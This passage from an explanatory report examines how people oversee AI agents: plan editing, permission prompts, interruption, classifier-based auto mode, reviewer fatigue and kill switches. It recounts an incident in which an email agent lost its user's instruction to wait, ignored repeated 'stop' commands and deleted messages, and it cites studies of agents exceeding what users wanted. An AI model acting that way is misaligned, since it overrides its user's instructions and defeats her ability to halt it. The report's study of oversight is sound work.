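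Once the system stops making a recommendation, clinicians can no longer accept or reject it, so no new data comes in that might show that dropping it was a mistake. The override rate also falls, which looks like success. Singh and colleagues recommend occasionally testing dropped recommendations and comparing the system's advice with clinical guidelines.

This framework, which grew out of work at a single deployment, has yet to be tested as a system. Singh and colleagues say that validation of its predictions is still under way. They report no trial in which learning from overrides improved recommendations or patients' health, and they acknowledge that the method could learn clinicians' biases against particular groups.

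The proposal also includes a dashboard that would show supervisors each clinician's estimated skill. This could direct training to the people who need it, but it could also lead clinicians to accept recommendations they doubt to avoid looking unskilled. The system would then learn from insincere agreement.

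## People who approve, redirect and stop AI agents

An AI agent carries out its own decisions, so by the time its user notices a mistake, the agent may already have sent an email or deleted a file. A clinician, by contrast, can reject a drug recommendation before the patient receives the drug.

### From a request to a result

Suppose Leila asks an agent to clear out an inbox of 6,000 messages. The agent consists of a language model and ordinary software around it. The model reads her request and writes a plan, then writes a first action, such as a search for newsletters more than a year old. The software runs the search and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. The model writes another action, and this continues until it writes a final report. Leila can act at several points:

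| Control | Example | What it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Editing the plan | She removes the step "delete old receipts" | All later actions |
| Granting or refusing permission | She refuses to let the agent delete 200 messages | One action |
| Interrupting | She pauses the agent when it opens the wrong folder | Everything, until she lets it continue |
| Giving a new instruction | She tells it to keep anything from her son's school | All later actions |
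| Stopping | She ends the task | All later actions |
| Undoing | She moves messages back out of the bin | Finished actions, where this is possible |

Refusing an agent permission overrides its decision, while giving it a new plan or instruction steers it. After a refusal, the agent will usually look for another way to do the task.

Stopping an agent does not undo what it has already done. Suppose that when Leila stops the agent, it has moved 1,200 messages to the bin, unsubscribed her from 40 mailing lists and sent three replies. She can restore the messages with a few clicks if the agent hasn't emptied the bin. She can rejoin the mailing lists one at a time, but she cannot take back the replies.

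There are also two ways to stop an agent. If Leila types "stop", the agent stops only if the software passes her message to the model in time and the model then stops producing actions. If she halts the process, she shuts down the program that carries out the actions, so nothing the model writes after that has any effect. Even then, the mail server may finish deleting a batch it has already accepted. A button labelled "Stop" could do either, and users can't tell which by looking at it.

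### The agent that kept deleting email

In February 2026, this difference caused trouble for Summer Yue, who directs work at Meta on making AI systems do what people intend. She had connected her inbox to OpenClaw, a program that lets an AI model act on its user's computer and accounts. She asked the agent to suggest what to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she told it to.

This had worked on a small test inbox. In a post that Willison (2026) reproduces, Yue explained that her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, during which the agent lost her instruction. Compaction compresses earlier text when a long session has filled the space available to the model, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*.

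Yue's screenshots show her asking the agent at 6:00 pm what it was doing. At 6:01 she told it not to do that, at 6:02 she told it to stop, and at 6:03 she told it to stop again, in capitals. The agent kept issuing commands. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* reports that she could not stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer running it and killed all the processes there. An AI-generated summary in OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) puts the loss at hundreds of emails, while the AI Incident Database's *Summer Yue* lists the case as an attempted deletion.

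Yue noticed the problem quickly, knew what she wanted and had full authority over her own inbox, but the control within reach did not work and she could stop the agent only from another machine. Her original safeguard was also unreliable, because the instruction to wait was only text that the model had to keep and follow. If she had given the agent permission to read her email but not delete it, compaction could not have removed that limit.

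The cause is uncertain. Yue had tried to delete every instruction telling the agent to be proactive, but said she might have missed one. When she complained afterwards, the agent apologised and promised that it would not happen again, but this promise was also only text that the next compaction could remove.

### Editing the plan

People who review an agent's plan can prevent mistakes before the agent acts. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested how well this works with 248 people and six simulated tasks. Some participants could edit the agent's plan, some could approve or change each action, some could do both, and some neither. Three of the six plans contained flaws. The table shows how often the agent ended up with the right result.

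| Task | No involvement | Approving actions | Editing the plan | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency (flawed plan) | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Change an alarm (correct plan) | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Plan a trip (correct plan) | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
| Average of all six tasks | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

The currency plan put two transactions into one step, but the agent could carry out only one action per step, so it skipped a transaction. Participants who could edit the plan could have fixed this by splitting the step, but few did. In the alarm task, where the plan was already correct, editing made the results worse. In the trip task, the plan was fine, but the agent often picked an itinerary that did not match the request. Editing the plan could not prevent this, but approving each action gave people a chance to correct it.

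The differences between the averages were not statistically significant. Being involved also increased participants' mental workload, and it did not make them better at judging when to trust the agent. Among people who could not edit the plans, the share who distrusted a flawed plan ranged from 3 to 21 percent, depending on the plan. As in the forecasting experiments, people who were able to change an output often could not tell whether it needed changing.

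The agent ran on GPT-3.5, a much weaker model than the ones people use now, and participants earned only 5 pence for each good plan or correct result. People planning their own holiday would probably check the itinerary more carefully. A newer model would also write fewer flawed plans, so people would have fewer mistakes to fix but could still introduce errors into correct plans.

### What permission prompts catch

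A permission prompt is a request for the user to approve one action before the agent carries it out. Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic, originally showed one before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93 percent of these prompts, and its later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a figure of 97 percent.

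Like other low override rates, these don't prove that users are careless, since most of the prompts were probably for safe commands. Users also rejected 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code showed them, so they don't approve everything. But someone may reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, so the rejection rate is weak evidence of whether users would spot a dangerous command.

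A controlled study gives better evidence. A research company hired by Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do programming work, and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm, because only the text of the prompt had changed. Anthropic also ran the same commands through auto mode, in which a second AI model checks actions and blocks those it classes as risky. Anthropic's figures give the following results:

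| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6 percent of the commands and auto mode caught 89 percent. Requiring approval from both would have caught 943 commands, only six more than auto mode alone.

Anthropic used these results to justify making auto mode the default in August 2026, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also weren't risking projects of their own. A system can catch dangerous commands by blocking too much, and this part of the study did not measure how often safe commands were blocked. In Anthropic's earlier tests, auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 real actions but missed 17 percent of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. Such cases are harder to catch than an obviously destructive command, because the same deletion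 can be right for one user and wrong for another.

The testers' attention also seems to have faded. They refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5 percent of those after 50 or more prompts. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping the review when they were short of time. An agent that learned its users' preferences from their approvals could therefore count commands they approved out of tiredness as ones they wanted.

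### What a prompt leaves out

Even an attentive user may not have enough information to decide. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let actions go ahead without a prompt. In 31, some of them also among the 80, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the script contains.

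A prompt reading "Permanently delete 212 messages, 9 with attachments" would be more useful to Leila than one showing the command. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that prompts should also show whether the user can recover from the action.

Sometimes the problem is a combination of actions. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that an action may not contain the information people need to judge it. Suppose the agent puts a letter from Leila's doctor in a folder called "Household" and later asks to share that folder with her lodger. The request looks harmless unless she remembers that the letter is in there.

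Permissions can also allow much more than the user asked for. Several practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* described agents that stayed within the permitted workspace but did more than expected. If Leila lets the agent delete messages from her inbox, that permission covers her receipts as well as the newsletters.

A fair test of permissions has to count both the necessary actions they block and the excessive actions they allow. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) does this by giving each participant 11 necessary actions and 7 excessive ones. At the end, participants see the actions that went ahead and say whether they wanted them.

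### What experienced users do

Anthropic published a study in February 2026 of how people use Claude Code. According to a summary on jc-aiwiki, new users automatically approved all actions in about 20 percent of sessions, while people with at least 750 sessions did so in more than 40 percent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for people with around ten sessions. A turn is the work the agent does between receiving a user's message and stopping.

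These figures are compatible because users who approve every action can correct the agent by refusing one, but have to interrupt it once they turn off approval prompts. Experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks, where more goes wrong. But the rise in interruptions is small, and The Decoder takes this to mean that people give agents much more freedom without intervening much more often.

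Growing trust is only one possible reason people stop approving an agent's actions manually. The study, as reproduced in The Greek Courier's *measuring ai agent autonomy in practice* (2026), notes that manual approval was the default at the time, so some people may simply have changed a setting they never liked. People who reach 750 sessions also differ from those who give up after ten, and may have been more comfortable with automation from the start.

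According to Anthropic, 62 percent of users had by June 2026 switched off approval prompts at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all prompts off, so better-written prompts can't protect them.

These logs don't measure attention. A turn without an interruption may come from a user who read every line and saw no reason to interrupt, or from one who was away from the screen. Half of all turns lasted less than about 45 seconds, so many users could have watched them. But the longest 0.1 percent of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, and few people will watch a screen for that long.

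### When people step in

To learn why people intervene, Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) had 20 people each complete 20 web tasks with an agent (*Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*). Half the tasks were the same for everyone, such as finding a flight within a budget, and participants chose the rest. In the shared tasks, the agent took an average of 7.1 steps and the person took 1.6.

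People stepped in when the agent made a mistake, got stuck or could not handle a complicated page, and when they realised that their request had been too vague. For example, someone who asks the agent to buy toothpaste might not remember that they care about the brand until they see the agent choosing the wrong one. People could not reliably catch this by reviewing the agent's plan, because they would not yet have thought of the objection.

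Guo and colleagues sorted participants into four groups. Hands-off users almost never intervened. Takeover users intervened rarely and late, and then usually finished the task themselves. Hands-on users intervened often and passed control back and forth. Collaborative users made short corrections early on and consistently handed the task back to the agent.

The researchers then trained models to predict when a person would step in. The best model predicted 85.3 percent of steps correctly. A rule that always predicts no intervention had the same accuracy, because people intervened at only about one step in seven. The model was better than that rule at predicting the timing of interventions, but still missed many of them.

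Even so, the 16 people who tried an agent that asked for help only at the predicted moments rated it 36.8 percent higher on average than the original 20 had rated the ordinary agent. Guo and colleagues attribute the whole improvement to the predictions, but their study can't establish this because they did not assign people to the two agents at random, and only four of the original 20 came back. The predictions are also based on moments when people stepped in, so they may miss errors that people tend to overlook.

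Watching an agent can still prevent some harm. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) studied people who supervised agents on websites with manipulative designs, such as those that push visitors to accept unwanted terms. In 14 of 16 tasks, people were less likely to fall for the manipulation when supervising an agent than in the comparison condition. They often avoided it by ending the task as soon as the agent did something unexpected, which left the task undone. They also tended to focus too narrowly on the agent. Eight participants described switching between its written plan and the live screen, and they often missed actions because the screen changed so fast.

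An agent also has to respond sensibly when someone interrupts it. When Leila tells the agent to keep school messages, for instance, it should check the 1,200 messages already in the bin as well as those still in the inbox. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) tests this ability by comparing web tasks in which the user changes the request partway through with the same tasks left uninterrupted, because an agent that fails after an interruption might have failed anyway.

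### Microsoft's two proposals for stopping an agent

In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own AI models. The code requires them to respect attempts to interrupt, correct or shut them down, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft sets security and safety rules for its AI models* (2026). They must also stay within the task they have authority for and stop when that authority expires. If Leila gave such an agent until six o'clock, it would have to stop then even if 500 newsletters remained. Reuters' *Microsoft drafts AI code to keep all future systems under human control* adds that the code treats any violation as a failure, even if the model finishes the task.

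Microsoft's code of conduct describes how models should behave, so it applies when someone types "stop" to a model. Microsoft had not yet trained any models on the code and planned to revise it before starting to use it in 2027. NDTV Profit's *Microsoft Publishes 'Humanist AI' Code Of Conduct As Superintelligence Looms* reports that Microsoft calls the code a "north star" and accepts that written objectives alone cannot guarantee good behaviour in unfamiliar situations.

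On 10 October, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, called for an "emergency brake" that would always let an authorised person pause or shut down a model mid-task, according to NDTV's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella Calls For 'Emergency Brake' On Advanced AI*. Business Standard's *Satya Nadella warns of AI insider risks, seeks stronger safety controls* explains that the controls would sit outside the model and would not rely on it to detect its own mistakes.

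Companies need both an external way to shut an agent down and a model that responds properly to "stop". An external control would have helped Yue if she could have reached it from her phone. But shutting a program down mid-task can leave a folder half moved, with no record of which messages are where. A model that responds properly to "stop" could finish the current move and list what it has done. The EU's AI Act similarly requires that stopping a high-risk system leave it in a safe state.

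Each company also has to decide who counts as Nadella's "authorised person". If an employee who sees an agent deleting customer records has to find a manager to stop it, the agent keeps deleting in the meantime. It would be safer to let anyone who works with the agent pause it, and require more authority to restart it, since an unnecessary pause usually does much less harm than a missed one.

### Frequent approval or a right to interrupt

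Asking people for approval more often can make them catch fewer dangerous actions. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) illustrates this with two systems, one that refers five actions a day to a reviewer and one that refers 500. The reviewer for the second system is so tired by the 300th harmless request that they approve a dangerous one.

The rates from Anthropic's study give a rough idea of the trade-off. If a reviewer catches 17 percent of dangerous actions when asked rarely and 5 percent when asked constantly, and software refers only some actions, including a share f of the dangerous ones, then the reviewer catches 0.17f of all dangerous actions. This exceeds 5 percent when f is above about 0.29, so even a filter that misses two thirds of the dangerous actions would do better than asking about everything. But a reviewer who catches only one in six of the dangerous actions they see is weak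 protection, so prompts would need to be clearer as well as fewer.

Checks also take time. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) compares confirmation during a task with confirmation only at the end, and schedules the checks to keep the total time as short as possible. A simplified calculation shows how this can work. Let c be the time one check takes, t the time needed to redo one step, and p the chance of an error at each step. If the user checks every k steps, an error goes unnoticed for about k/2 steps on average, so the cost per step is roughly

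c/k + ptk/2.

This is lowest when k = √(2c/(pt)). If a check takes 10 seconds, redoing a step takes 5 seconds and 2 percent of steps go wrong, Leila should check about every 14 steps. The calculation assumes that she spots every error and can redo the work. If the agent permanently deletes messages, a check 14 steps later cannot restore them.

Users who monitor an agent and can interrupt it avoid constant prompts, but they have to notice problems in time. Drivers lose track of what their car is doing when they rarely have to intervene, and people watching an agent probably do too. The agent may also act faster than they can react. If it deletes two messages a second and Leila needs 30 seconds to notice and stop it, she loses 60 messages. That is a nuisance if the messages go to a bin, but the same delay could be a disaster if the agent is making payments.

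The best choice therefore depends mostly on whether the user can undo the action. Leila could let the agent sort messages and move them to the bin without asking, as long as she can pause it and restore everything afterwards. It should ask before emptying the bin or sending a reply, and software outside the model should enforce this. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes industry practice moving in this direction, with agents that flag irreversible actions, let people change a proposed action, and accept new directions mid-task. Amazon's Bedrock Agents, for example, can ask the user to confirm an action, or return control so that the user can change the details first.

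Automated checks such as auto mode can cover many of the remaining actions, and according to Anthropic's evidence they catch far more obvious dangers than tired people do. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes themselves. The testers' results suggest that this will work only if reviews are rare enough that users actually read the changes.
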